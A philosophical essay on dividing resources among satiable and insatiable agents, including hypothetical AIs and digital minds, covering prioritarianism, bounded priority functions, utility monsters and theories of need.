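A claim based on efficiency can thus favour either the easily satisfied or the insatiable. On the worst-to-best scale, the mind that wants the button pressed has an overwhelming claim, since a moment's effort takes it from 0 to 1, but it has no claim on anything once the button is pressed. L always has a claim to another unit, which may be weak or strong depending on the scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber's second argument reverses the first of these judgements. If agents get most of their satisfaction from the first few units, their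 utility curve bends sharply, which makes them very risk-averse. Shulman and Bostrom would describe such a mind as easy to please, while Fleurbaey and Zuber would describe it as carrying a burden. Preferences alone can't decide which description is right, because the curve is the same in both cases.

The number of satiable agents also matters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can copy itself quickly, and that a fast-growing population could make demands for support "effectively insatiable". Each copy of S would need only ten units, but together the copies would behave like a linear agent, because every further ten units would satisfy one more of them.

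Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries: give everything to humans, give everything to the super-beneficiaries, or give 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be over 90% as good as giving humans everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% vast by present standards.

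Similar arithmetic can help the parties choose between S and L even if they can't agree on a scale. Suppose each of S's ten units is worth 1/10, and each unit is worth some unknown amount *c* to L. If *c* is more than 1/10, giving L all 100 units is best, for a total of 100*c*. Serving S first yields 1 + 90*c*, which falls short by less than 10*c*, or 10% of the best total. If *c* is less than 1/10, serving S first is best, and giving L everything can lose a much larger share. At *c* = 1/100 it loses 0.9 out of 1.9, or 47%, and the loss approaches 100% as *c* gets smaller. Serving S first therefore doesn't always maximise the total, but it always comes within 10% of the best. With a million units to share, the shortfall would never exceed a thousandth of one per cent of the best total.

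This is a good reason to serve satiable goals first when the scale is uncertain, but only if those goals together need a small share of the stock. If S needed 90 units out of 100, serving it first could lose up to 90% of the best total. A hundred thousand copies of S, each needing as little as the original, would use up the whole million.

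## Giving priority to the worse off when well-being has no ceiling

If two agents have linear utility functions on a shared scale, adding up their utilities gives no reason to move anything from the one with a thousand units to the one with none. Many people would say there is a reason, because the second agent is so much worse off. Prioritarianism is the standard way to make that judgement precise.

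Derek Parfit brought prioritarianism to wide attention in a 1991 lecture. He began with a choice described by Thomas Nagel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts. A parent can move the family to the city, where one child could get treatment for a serious illness, or to a suburb, which would suit the other, healthy child. Parfit put the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child's at 10 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, yet choosing the city seems at least defensible. One explanation is that the city leaves the children less unequal. Parfit's prioritarian explanation is that the ill child's gain matters more because that child is badly off, not because the other child is better off. In the same way, people at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody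 lived lower down.

These explanations lead to different conclusions once S has all it can use. Someone who values equality in itself must think that destroying L's surplus would be good in one way, because it would bring L closer to S even though nobody would gain, while a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

The usual formula ranks outcomes by

*W* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … ,

where each *w* is one party's well-being and *g* is the priority function. The condition that separates this from a plain sum is the Pigou-Dalton principle. It holds that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off party to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. For example, well-being levels of (7, 5, 25, 5) are better than (10, 2, 25, 5). The principle concerns transfers of well-being, unlike the transfers of money that Fleurbaey and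 Zuber discuss. Two further conditions lead to the formula. The ranking must not depend on how well off unaffected parties are (separability), and sufficiently small changes in well-being must not overturn it (continuity). If well-being is all that matters, more of it is always better, and it makes no difference who has which level, then only prioritarian rankings meet all three conditions.

Matthew Adler defends Pigou-Dalton by arguing that each person has a claim in favour of the outcome that is better for them. In a pure transfer, one person gains exactly what the other loses, so if anything besides the size of the change affects the strength of a claim, it will be how well off each person is, and that favours the worse off. Nils Holtug holds that moral value attaches to a gain combined with the level at which it occurs, and that the same gain has more value at a lower level. A utilitarian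 can answer both by denying that levels matter. Neither argument establishes how quickly *g* should flatten, which is the main issue when one party's well-being can rise without limit.

### Comparing levels as well as gains

L's preferences are linear, but how far priority favours L still depends on how well off it is to begin with. Suppose S and L have only 15 units to share, and each unit adds one unit of well-being to whoever gets it, up to S's limit of ten. The unweighted sum of well-being is the same for every division that gives S no more than ten. If S and L are equally well off with nothing, any strictly concave *g* gives them 7.5 units each. If L with nothing is already five units better off than S, S gets 10 and L gets 5. If L starts five units worse off, S gets 5 and L gets 10. We cannot tell from either agent's preferences over gambles which starting point is correct.

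A normalisation can supply levels of well-being as well as units, but it may reverse which agent counts as worse off. Suppose S has 10 units of resources and L has 90. If well-being rises by one for each unit that an agent can use, L is nine times as well off as S. On a scale from 0 at each agent's worst outcome to 1 at its best, S is at 1 and L is at 0.9, so L counts as worse off.

The encyclopedia entry also covers only the lifetime well-being of human beings and leaves even other animals for future research. If L were an AI with preferences about paperclips but no well-being, there would be nothing to apply *g* to.

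Suppose instead that all three agents have well-being on a common scale. Each is at zero with no resources, and at first each gains one unit of well-being per unit of resources. S's well-being therefore stops at 10, B's is 10(1 − e^(−*x*/10)), and L's equals its resources. If only S and L are present and *g* is the square root, S gets 10 units of resources and L gets 90. With B included, the divisions of 100 units are as follows, to the nearest unit.

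| Priority function | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 0 to 10 | 0 | the rest |
| √*w* | 10 | 12 | 78 |
| ln(1 + *w*) | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 1 − e^(−*w*/10) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Leximin | 10 | 80 | 10 |

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off and considers the next worst off only to break ties. It gives B 80 units because B gains so little from additional units that it keeps falling behind. The last 60 units raise B's well-being only from 8.6 to just under 10. S has all it can use under every version of priority, so stronger priority moves resources from L to B. Stronger priority therefore gives more to an agent whose well-being is hard to raise, which is very different from serving easily satisfied goals first.

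### Can one agent still take everything?

In the table, L is no better than anyone else at turning resources into well-being. The case is harder when one agent is much better at it, like Nozick's utility monster. Suppose that ten agents each have a well-being of 10 and an eleventh has none. Taking everything from the ten would reduce them to zero and raise the eleventh to some level *w*. This would increase total well-being if *w* exceeded 100. How far does giving priority to the worse off raise that threshold?

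With the square root, the ten lose 10 × √10, which equals √1,000, so the takeover is an improvement once *w* exceeds 1,000. With ln(1 + *w*), they lose 10 × ln 11, and *w* must exceed 11¹⁰ − 1, or about 26 billion. With 1 − e^(−*w*/10), they lose about 6.3, and the eleventh agent can never gain more than 1, so the takeover is never an improvement.

Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, proves that this holds generally. An arbitrarily large harm to someone badly off can be outweighed by a large enough benefit to a fixed group of others if and only if *g* has no upper bound. If *g* can never exceed *c*, then *n* beneficiaries who all start at level *w* or higher can add at most *n* × (*c* − *g*(*w*)), however much they receive, so a sufficiently severe harm outweighs their combined benefit.

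Philosophers mostly use two families of priority function, and only some members of the first are bounded:

- Atkinson functions have the form *w*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ln *w* when γ is 1. A higher γ gives more priority, and the function is bounded above only if γ is more than 1. (The square root corresponds to γ = ½.)
- Kolm-Pollak functions have the form −e^(−β*w*), with β above zero. They are all bounded above.

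Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak rankings also depend on different features of the well-being scale. An Atkinson ranking stays the same if everyone's well-being numbers are doubled but can change if ten is added to each. The opposite is true of a Kolm-Pollak ranking.

In Parfit's example, favouring the city requires giving a good deal of priority to the worse off. With his numbers, the square root and the logarithm both still favour the suburb. An Atkinson function favours the city only when γ is about 1.9 or more, well inside the range where the function is bounded. The numbers were only illustrations, but they show that someone can need a bounded function to get the expected answer in an ordinary family decision, even without considering utility monsters.

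Boundedness protects people less, however, when harms are limited, and Nojoumian's proof assumes that harms can be arbitrarily deep. If nobody can fall below zero, then even with 1 − e^(−*w*/10), a newcomer's rise from zero to 11 outweighs one agent's fall from 10 to zero. One newcomer's gain, however large, can't outweigh the same fall for two agents, and it could justify lowering ten agents from 10 to no less than about 7.6 each. But if seven newcomers each rose from zero to 24, their gains would outweigh the fall of all ten agents to zero.

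Where the function levels off matters too. With 1 − e^(−*w*/1,000), which is equally bounded, a single newcomer outweighs the ruin of the ten at a level of about 105, only slightly above the level the plain sum requires. Under that function, a group at level 10 would need at least 101 members to be protected from one newcomer.

### The Monstrous Conclusion

*The Monstrous Conclusion* (Stroppa 2024) considers a utility monster that takes nothing from anyone. Its title refers to the claim that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Ranking populations by total well-being implies this, because one individual's well-being could exceed the whole population's. Ranking them by average well-being also implies it, as do views that combine total and average, and views on which a life adds value only above some critical level. The original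 population need never exist, so the monster harms nobody, and as the only individual it can't be part of any inequality. Any objection therefore has to concern how much one individual's well-being can be worth.

Parfit thought that Nozick's monster was "a deep impossibility" whose life we cannot even dimly imagine. Stroppa replies that philosophers reason about enormous populations even though these are also hard to imagine. We need only grasp that no amount of well-being for one individual would be an adequate substitute. The monster's life might also be mundane, if a pleasant existence keeps gaining value the longer it lasts. A digital mind that ran for long enough could then be such a monster.

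An upper limit on well-being would rule out such an individual. L could want ever more paperclips, but its life would eventually stop getting better. Philosophers disagree about whether extending a happy life eventually stops improving it, and Stroppa declines to assume that it does. A theory that handles unlimited well-being also covers the limited case, but the reverse isn't true.

Stroppa's solution is *Asymptotic Prioritarianism*, in which *g* approaches an upper limit but never reaches it. More well-being always makes an individual's life count for more, but never beyond that limit. The combined contribution of many individuals has no limit, so a large enough population is better than any monster.

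### What a bound costs

Stroppa argues that prioritarians have already accepted most of this solution's drawbacks. The argument starts from Non-trivial Priority. Suppose a prioritarian would take 101 units from someone at 1,000 to give 101 to someone at 10, but would refuse if the recipient got only 100. That person gives priority to the worse off only in name. Non-trivial Priority requires that there be some multiplier *m* greater than 1 such that, for any gain and any level, it is better to give the gain to someone at that level than to give *m* times as much to someone sufficiently better off.

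The principle can be applied repeatedly. A gain of Δ at level *w*₀ is better than *m*Δ at some higher level *w*₁, which is better than *m*²Δ at some still higher level *w*₂. After *n* steps, Δ at *w*₀ is better than *m*ⁿΔ at *w*ₙ. Even if *m* is only 1.01, the multiplier passes 1,000 after 695 steps. So for any multiplier, however large, Δ at *w*₀ is better than that multiple of Δ at some high enough level. Stroppa calls this the Trade-off Condition and finds it troubling, but accepts it as a consequence of taking priority seriously.

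Asymptotic Prioritarianism implies the stronger Absolute Priority Condition: for any gain at any level, there is a higher level at which no gain, however large, would be better. The Trade-off Condition lets that higher level depend on the size of the larger gain, whereas the Absolute Priority Condition requires a single level that works for gains of every size. Under the square root, one unit for someone at zero is better than 1,000 units for anyone above 249,500, but a large enough gain to a person at that level would still outweigh it. Under 1 − e^(−*w*/10), one unit for someone at zero is better than any gain to someone above 23.5.

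Stroppa regards this as a modest further step for anyone who accepts the Trade-off Condition, but it seems less modest when the level is 23.5. A more gradual function would raise that level, but it would then protect only larger groups, as the ten agents' case showed.

A theory must accept something of this kind to avoid the Monstrous Conclusion. Suppose a population is worse than some monster, and its members' lives improve by small steps until it is at least as good as any monster could be. Suppose also that the monster's well-being rises by any amount at each step. The population can become at least as good as the monster only if, at some step, a small improvement to one of its members counts for at least as much as any rise for the monster. A function that became flat at some level would require this only below that level, but Stroppa objects to so sharp a threshold.

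The argument's starting principle is its weaker point. The function *w* + √*w* is strictly concave and satisfies Pigou-Dalton, but its slope never falls below 1, so priority for the worse off fades away among people who are all very well off. Someone who gives priority only because some lives go badly might accept this and would avoid the Trade-off Condition, but would have no defence against the utility monster.

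A separate difficulty arises when populations differ in size. If *g* is 1 − e^(−*w*/10) and populations are ranked by the sum of *g*, 106 lives at level 1 are better than ten lives at level 100, although they contain about a tenth of the well-being. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis 2022) describes the objection that prioritarianism can favour spreading less well-being over more people. Stroppa agrees that this makes a simple sum unpromising, and suggests counting only well-being above some critical level, which would give barely worthwhile lives no positive value. This has the known problems of critical levels, and Stroppa doesn't endorse any complete theory.

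### Weights that depend on rank

Another approach is to weight people by their position in the distribution. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, studies a family of rules that rank everyone from lowest to highest lifetime utility, apply a function that can differ by rank, and add up the results. To exclude utility monsters, Pivato proposes the condition that for any finite number of people, some population is better than every population of that size, however well off its members are. Stroppa thinks this condition is too strong, since it isn't monstrous if, for any given alternative, some population of billions of flourishing people is better.

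Weighting well-being by rank alone doesn't prevent a takeover. If the worst off of the eleven agents gets a weight of 11, the next 10, and so on down to 1 for the best off, the original distribution scores 550. After the takeover, the score equals the newcomer's well-being, so the takeover scores higher if that well-being exceeds 550. This is a weaker defence than the square root. Rank-based rules also need bounded functions to exclude monsters, although the bound can vary with population size.

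Stroppa's main objection is that these rules make a choice depend on people whom it doesn't affect. The encyclopedia entry gives an example with weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. Able and Baker can have 50 and 100 or 54 and 90, while Rick, who lives far away, has 70 either way. The second option is better, by 392 to 390. If Rick has 10 instead, the first is better, by 230 to 228. Parfit made a similar objection to averages, remarking that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. For agents dividing galaxies, the choice might depend on every civilisation they have never met.

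Pivato acknowledges and accepts this drawback, which may matter less in a large universe. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough people are unaffected by a choice, many non-additive rules agree with some additive rule. In that case, using ranks would make little difference in practice, and we would again have to decide how quickly weights should diminish.

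### Small judgements with large consequences

The philosophers Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson have shown that judgements about modest cases, a natural way to settle that question, commit prioritarians to much stronger conclusions. Suppose that whenever two people are equally well off, at any level, a prioritarian would refuse to take half a unit of well-being from one to give a whole unit to the other. Then the unit just above any level *w* must count for less than the half-unit just below it. Because *g* flattens as it rises, that half-unit counts for at most half as much as the whole unit below *w*. So each unit counts for less than half as much as the one before it. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, all the units above *w* together count for less than the single unit below it. The prioritarian must therefore refuse to take one unit from one of two equally well-off people to give the other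 any amount, however large.

The results are similar when gains and losses are expressed as percentages. Nojoumian reports that if doubling everyone's well-being doesn't change the ranking, then someone who refuses to impose a 0.9% loss for a 1% gain must refuse to impose a 10% loss for any gain, however large. Even refusing a 0.99% loss for a 1% gain requires an Atkinson function with γ above 1, which is bounded, though the bound is so remote that it would almost never affect a decision.

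Nebel and Stefánsson present this as a dilemma for prioritarians, who must either give up priority in small cases or accept an extreme form of it in large ones. Nojoumian takes it as support for bounded functions, since only those fit our judgements about small trades. Both positions are consistent, and which one is better depends on whether our judgements about small trades are more reliable than those about enormous gains. When the group contains only people, we can dismiss judgements about enormous gains as fanciful. We can't do so as easily when the group includes L, because enormous gains for L are among the options.

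### Priority for groups

Even a bounded function may not protect humans from a large number of digital minds. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, starts from Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries and supposes that the resources for one happy human could sustain ten of them, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten increases the sum under any ordinary priority function. With the square root, if the human counts for 1, the ten count for 100. If *g* became flat at the highest human level, the ten would still count for more because there are ten of them. Each such replacement therefore counts as an improvement, even if it is repeated until no humans are left.

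Hong proposes applying *g* to each group's total well-being instead of to each individual's. If super-beneficiaries turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, the square root gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. The logarithm splits them about evenly, because multiplying a group's well-being by 1,000 adds the same constant to its logarithm whatever share it has. For any Atkinson function, if one group is *k* times as efficient as the other, its share is *k*^((1−γ)/γ) times the other's. When γ is 2, the super-beneficiaries get only about 3%. So efficiency increases a group's share when γ is below 1 and reduces it when γ is above 1. The function is also bounded when γ is above 1.

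Hong supports the proposal by appealing to judgements about diversity and past injustice. For example, many people would preserve the last polar bears' habitat instead of building a mall that would produce more total well-being. But the rule can have odd results when a few royals live splendidly and enormous masses have lives barely worth living. The masses can have the greater total well-being, so the rule may favour creating one more tolerably happy royal over doubling the well-being of everyone in the masses. Hong suggests either measuring a group's well-being differently or accepting the result, since humans might be in the position of the masses relative to super-beneficiaries and in that of the royals relative to insects.

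The rule also depends on who counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it favours the super-beneficiaries again. Merely splitting a group can raise the score. With the square root, one group with a total of 1,000 scores 31.6, while two groups with 500 each score 44.7. To keep invented divisions from counting as improvements, Hong treats populations with different groups as incomparable. Creating a new group by oppressing some people therefore doesn't count as making the world worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

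Hong suggests that groups should reflect features that explain large differences in well-being, such as whether someone is a human or a super-beneficiary. But Hong holds that nobody can identify the relevant groups without judging which distributions are better. Those judgements would greatly affect the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, humanity's share would fall from a half to an eleventh if the super-beneficiaries counted as ten equally efficient groups instead of one.

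## What makes something a need rather than a want

Priority weights depend on how well off each party is, which is different from what it needs. S has the same utility function whether its ten units would repair its cooling system or complete its set of ornaments, so something other than that function must make the repair a need. Most philosophers who write about need try to explain it in terms of harm.

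### Necessity and harm

In ordinary speech, many claims of need have no moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the examples of a Ferrari that needs new leather seats and terrorists who need access to bomb-making equipment. The political philosopher Brian Barry held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to do Y", and that only the value of Y matters. If Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, the reason to give her one is to prevent the sunburn. If Barry is right, people who propose to weight by need are weighting by the value of certain ends, and they still have to defend those ends.

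David Wiggins replied to Barry that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, people need something for a purpose, which can be almost anything. In the categorical sense, the purpose is part of the word's meaning, because people need what they must have to avoid harm. For example, someone who heard that a baby needs its diaper changed would not ask what for. Barry could answer that avoiding harm is just one more purpose. But when dividing resources, the parties would have to find out much the same thing on either view, namely whether going without would harm someone, and how badly.

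Wiggins also distinguished several things that affect how serious a need is, including the gravity of the harm and how urgently someone must act to prevent it. A need is *entrenched* if it is hard to modify, and *substitutable* if something else would serve instead. Vital needs, the ones that matter morally on this account, involve grave harm and are both entrenched and scarcely substitutable. S's need for cooling would be vital if overheating would destroy S, if S could not move to hardware that runs cooler, and if no cheaper repair would work. Any of these facts could change without changing S's preferences between gambles over resources.

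According to the encyclopedia entry, Harry Frankfurt's 1984 account addresses the same problem by distinguishing three kinds of need. Some needs depend on a desire the person could choose not to have. Others depend on a desire the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction. Others don't depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt held that going without harms the person only in the last two cases, so only those needs have special moral force.

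S's ornaments seem to belong with the desires one could give up, but L is harder to classify. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs in Scott Alexander's story can rewrite their own goals, which suggests control. Yet an agent that cares only about paperclips has no motive to stop caring about them, except as part of a deal that yields more paperclips. If we therefore say that L can't give up its desire, L resembles the addict. But a craving harms an addict in ways we can describe, including distress and a damaged life. Being unable to give up a desire wouldn't by itself show that frustrating it does L comparable harm.

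### Having enough

Preventing all serious harm brings everybody up to some minimum level. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal", Frankfurt defended a general principle based on such a minimum, the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have equal amounts. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) finds serious problems in his arguments for the doctrine. It describes "enough" as a standard of reasonable contentment that can vary with a person's aims and circumstances.

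This standard suits S, which has enough at ten units, but is awkward for L. If "enough" depends only on an agent's aims, L never has enough and so always has a claim, even though the doctrine is meant to limit claims. Appealing to what is "reasonable" can avoid this result, but then someone other than L has to decide when L ought to be content.

The standard objection to any threshold is that it makes tiny differences decisive. Suppose the line is at a well-being of 5 and helping those below it takes absolute priority. If one agent is at 4.99 and another is at 5, a gain of 0.01 for the first outranks a gain of 50 for the second, although they are almost equally well off. A rule that maximises the number of agents at or above the line can favour those just below it over those who are much worse off. If one unit of well-being could lift either ten agents from 4.9 to 5 or one agent from 1 to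 2, the rule would favour the ten.

Roger Crisp's version gives greater weight to greater needs and uses a threshold to exclude trivial ones. Otherwise, relieving enough minor headaches could outweigh one person's kidney transplant. Under Crisp's threshold, headaches count only if resources are left over. Crisp acknowledges that "where the threshold falls, of course, is the key question". The weights in the poverty-line normalisation depended on the same kind of choice. Replacing a sharp threshold with a band in which claims gradually lose weight would produce a priority function that flattens quickly, with the drawbacks of such functions.

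In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz applied the idea of satiability to moral principles instead of agents. He called a principle satiable if it can be met completely, and insatiable if it can always be met to a higher degree. *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (Edward 2022) gives Raz's example that the principle of making people happy is satiable, while the principle of maximising pleasure isn't. Raz thought utilitarians were wrong to interpret the first as the second, and held that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. He also held that these ideals are "diminishing", meaning roughly that the reasons they supply weaken as people come closer to having what the ideals require.

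The distinction helps with L because a satiable principle can apply to an insatiable agent. If L's needs are finite, "Nobody should lack what they need" could be completely fulfilled in a group that includes L, even though L would still want more, whereas "Maximise total satisfaction" never could be. Raz's satiable principles would therefore limit what others owe L without denying that L prefers more. They would not determine who gets the surplus once everyone's needs are met.

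Edward objects that Raz contradicts himself in a later discussion of a lifeguard who can't reach everyone who is drowning, with three people on one side and two on the other. Raz says there is reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closest to complying with it. Edward argues that if a moral theory allows impossible demands, it can't exclude insatiable principles. But impossible demands seem quite different from insatiable ones. The lifeguard's task would be complete if all five people were safe, although nobody can complete it that day. In the same way, S's goal is satiable even when only six units are available.

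A more practical worry is that needs may have no limit, which the encyclopedia entry calls the problem of "bottomless pits". Dialysis and organ transplants are expensive, and medical research keeps producing treatments that could prolong or improve life, so there may always be more that a health service could do. Whether something is needed is therefore separate from whether the demand for it is satiable, since S's desire for ornaments can be satisfied even though S doesn't need them, and a patient's serious medical needs could be practically endless. Defenders of need reply that its weight can vary with the resources available and the burden on whoever has to help, so a need doesn't automatically override everything else.

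### The monument and the millionth copy

Harm also separates the strength of a claim from the strength of a desire. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's claims *subjective* if it depends only on their preferences, and *objective* otherwise. His best-known example is someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to a god. That person cares more about the monument than about eating properly, but it doesn't follow that strangers have as much reason to help with the monument as to help them get enough to eat. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the example in order to dispute it.

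Suppose an agent, L, wants unlimited copies of a sculpture and would let its own hardware fail to free enough material for one more. On a subjective standard, L's claim to the material is at least as strong as its claim to working hardware, and it is as strong for the millionth copy as for the first. On Scanlon's view, L's willingness to sacrifice its hardware shows how L ranks the copy and the hardware, but how much others should do to provide either depends on what kind of interest is at stake.

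The example doesn't depend on L's being insatiable, since Scanlon's builder wants only one monument and might be perfectly satisfied once it stood. The argument implies that the builder's claim to help is weaker than a claim to food, not that the builder has no claim. A rule based on it could still put some resources into monuments or copies, particularly if nobody was hungry.

People who think preferences should decide have a good reply in James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment that would improve their health. The equipment looks more like a need, but the scholars would rather have the extension. It would be odd to insist that others must give them the thing they value less. The choice affects the scholars' own lives, and they presumably know what libraries and exercise are like.

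Griffin's example is strongest as an argument about how people should be able to use what others give them, while Scanlon's is about how much others should give. We can accept both if need determines the size of each person's share and people can spend their shares as they like. The hungry builder would get the price of a decent diet in cash and could buy stone with it. This compromise doesn't entirely settle the matter, and it raises the question of whether to give cash or benefits in kind, because a builder who buys stone will be hungry again next week. Others must then either pay for food a second time, which in effect pays for the monument, or refuse food to a hungry person.

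Scanlon thought that people do seem to use objective standards, but he described the reasons for doing so as "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular, for example, if we called food a need because claims to it are urgent, and then explained the urgency by saying that food is a need. That would not explain why the builder's priorities should count for less.

### Expensive tastes

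A related dispute concerns expensive tastes. Ronald Dworkin imagined someone who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and fine claret, and is then less satisfied than other people on the same income. Making everyone equally satisfied would require giving this person extra money. Dworkin thought that was unfair to people with cheaper tastes, and proposed equalising resources instead. On his view, others may owe compensation for a disability, which counts as a shortage of resources, but not for a taste that someone is glad to have.

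Dworkin decided how much compensation people should get for illness or disability by asking what insurance most of them would have bought if they had not known their own medical needs. L's utility is linear, so L would refuse any policy that charged even slightly more than the average payout to cover costs. A more risk-averse agent like B would pay the extra. Among S, B and L, the test would therefore provide least for L, the agent that always wants more, but only because of L's attitude to gambles, which has no obvious connection with what can harm L.

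G. A. Cohen replied to Dworkin that egalitarians should instead distinguish what people are responsible for from what is merely their bad luck, and that some expensive tastes are bad luck. In one of Cohen's examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which is expensive. If Paul didn't choose these tastes, Cohen saw a case for subsidising his photography.

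This disagreement is more acute for artificial agents. L may never have chosen its goal, since its designers or its training could have produced it. Under Cohen's criterion, that looks like bad luck and therefore a reason to compensate L, possibly without end. Dworkin would count the goal as L's own, so L couldn't call it a handicap unless it wanted to be rid of it. But Cohen's argument is about disadvantage, so it too would apply to L only if unmade sculptures left L worse off.

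Responsibility and need can also conflict. If S wrecked its cooling system through carelessness, it still needs a new one. Luck egalitarians, who want to compensate people only for disadvantages they aren't responsible for, would give S no claim. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics call this harsh, because it abandons people whose own negligence has put them in danger. Someone who weights by need would base S's claim on what will happen to S without a new system, however the need arose.

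### Needs that depend on what others have

The needs and tastes discussed so far do not depend on what other people have. John Maynard Keynes thought it crucial to distinguish these from needs that do. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. The obvious objection was that human needs seem insatiable. Keynes answered by dividing them into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever other people's situation, and these might be satisfied fairly soon, in the sense that we would prefer to turn our energies to other things. We feel relative needs only if satisfying them lifts us above other people, and these may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

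Suppose that a fourth agent, R, is fully satisfied when it has 10% more than L, and that R and L share whatever S and B leave. R needs 44 units if they share 84, and 440,000 if they share 840,000. R's goal is satiable in the narrow sense that some amount would satisfy it at any given moment, but that amount grows in proportion to the stock, so no increase in wealth will leave R needing a negligible share. If L also wanted 10% more than R, no division could satisfy both of them, however large the stock.

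On the harm account, most of what Keynes called relative needs would be wants, but some needs do depend on other people's standard of living. David Miller defines harm as being unable to live a minimally decent life in one's own society. Food is a need in every society, while literacy is a need only in some, including any technologically advanced one. Everyone in a society can meet a relative need like literacy at the same time, but they can't all satisfy a desire to be above average.

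The desire for superiority may also affect what people produce. *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren of John Maynard Keynes* presents a simple model in which growth continues indefinitely only if research is cheap to begin or some needs are insatiable. It finds that when relative needs are the main source of insatiability, the growth they sustain is typically of the "wrong kind". In a group that includes R, a larger stock does not guarantee less conflict.

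### An experiment with grapefruit and avocados

Philosophers' examples suggest that people treat needs and tastes differently even when the numbers are the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested this in *On Dividing Justly* by asking people to choose the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards.

In the needs version, both men value the fruit only as a source of "vitamin F", and more of the vitamin is always better. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's body extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. In the tastes version, Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket. Their utility functions are the same in both versions, with Jones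 getting 100 from each grapefruit and Smith getting 50 from each fruit of either kind.

Each respondent chose from five divisions. Apart from the equal split of both fruits, all of them give Smith every avocado.

| Division | Needs version (163 people) | Tastes version (122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 8% | 9% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% |
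| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% |
| Jones gets all 12 grapefruit | 2% | 35% |

Giving Jones eight grapefruit leaves each man with 800 milligrams. Giving him all 12 raises the total from 1,600 milligrams to 1,800, the maximum. Most people gave up that extra ninth of the total to make the men equal when the fruit met a need, but the most popular choice when it satisfied a taste was to maximise the total.

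Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced what Smith could absorb to 20 milligrams from each piece of fruit. Equalising the amounts Smith and Jones absorbed now required giving Jones only four grapefruit, which cut the combined total from a possible 1,440 milligrams to 800. Even so, 82% of 146 people chose that division. In the matching version about tastes, where Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, 6% of 102 people chose the equalising division and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. People were much more willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism than for liking fruit less.

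When Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams from each piece of fruit, an equal division gave each man 200 milligrams and lost about 69% of the possible total. Of the 52 people who answered this version, 38% still chose equality, but 27% preferred to give each man six grapefruit. Few people seem to think that need outweighs any loss in the total, which fits the view that its weight varies.

These results are a problem for any rule that uses only utility functions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared nine methods, including maximising the total, maximising the smaller share of utility, and several kinds of bargaining. Each method must give the same division in the needs version as in the tastes version. But the experiment doesn't show exactly what people were responding to. Respondents to the needs version weren't told that either man would fall ill without the vitamin, and both men are linear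 agents, for whom more is always better. Respondents may have assumed that a shortage would be harmful, or they may have trusted milligrams more than offers of money as a common scale.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also doubt that real cases can be sorted so neatly. They mention Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. This requirement could be a need, a taste, or a fact about what the sculptor can produce. L, with its unlimited copies, is similarly hard to classify.

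### What an artificial agent could need

Accounts of need usually start from human life. David Braybrooke lists what people must have in order to be citizens, parents, householders and workers. Len Doyal and Ian Gough start with physical health and the ability to deliberate and choose, then add clean water, housing and safe childbearing. Little of this applies to a machine, but an artificial agent's "needs" might be at least three other things.

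L's needs might be the inputs to its goals. L needs metal to make paperclips, just as an arsonist needs a match to start a fire. This instrumental need gives others no reason to help unless the goal deserves help. If it counted anyway, an agent could increase its needs just by wanting more.

Continued operation is a more promising candidate for a need, since it resembles survival. But death is a grave harm to people partly because it is irreversible. If somebody can stop a program, keep a complete copy and restart it next year, the interruption may be closer to a long sleep. In Wiggins's terms, a program that can run on many machines has a substitutable need for any one of them. An agent may also value operating only because it can't make paperclips while switched off, in which case continued operation is one more means to its goal.

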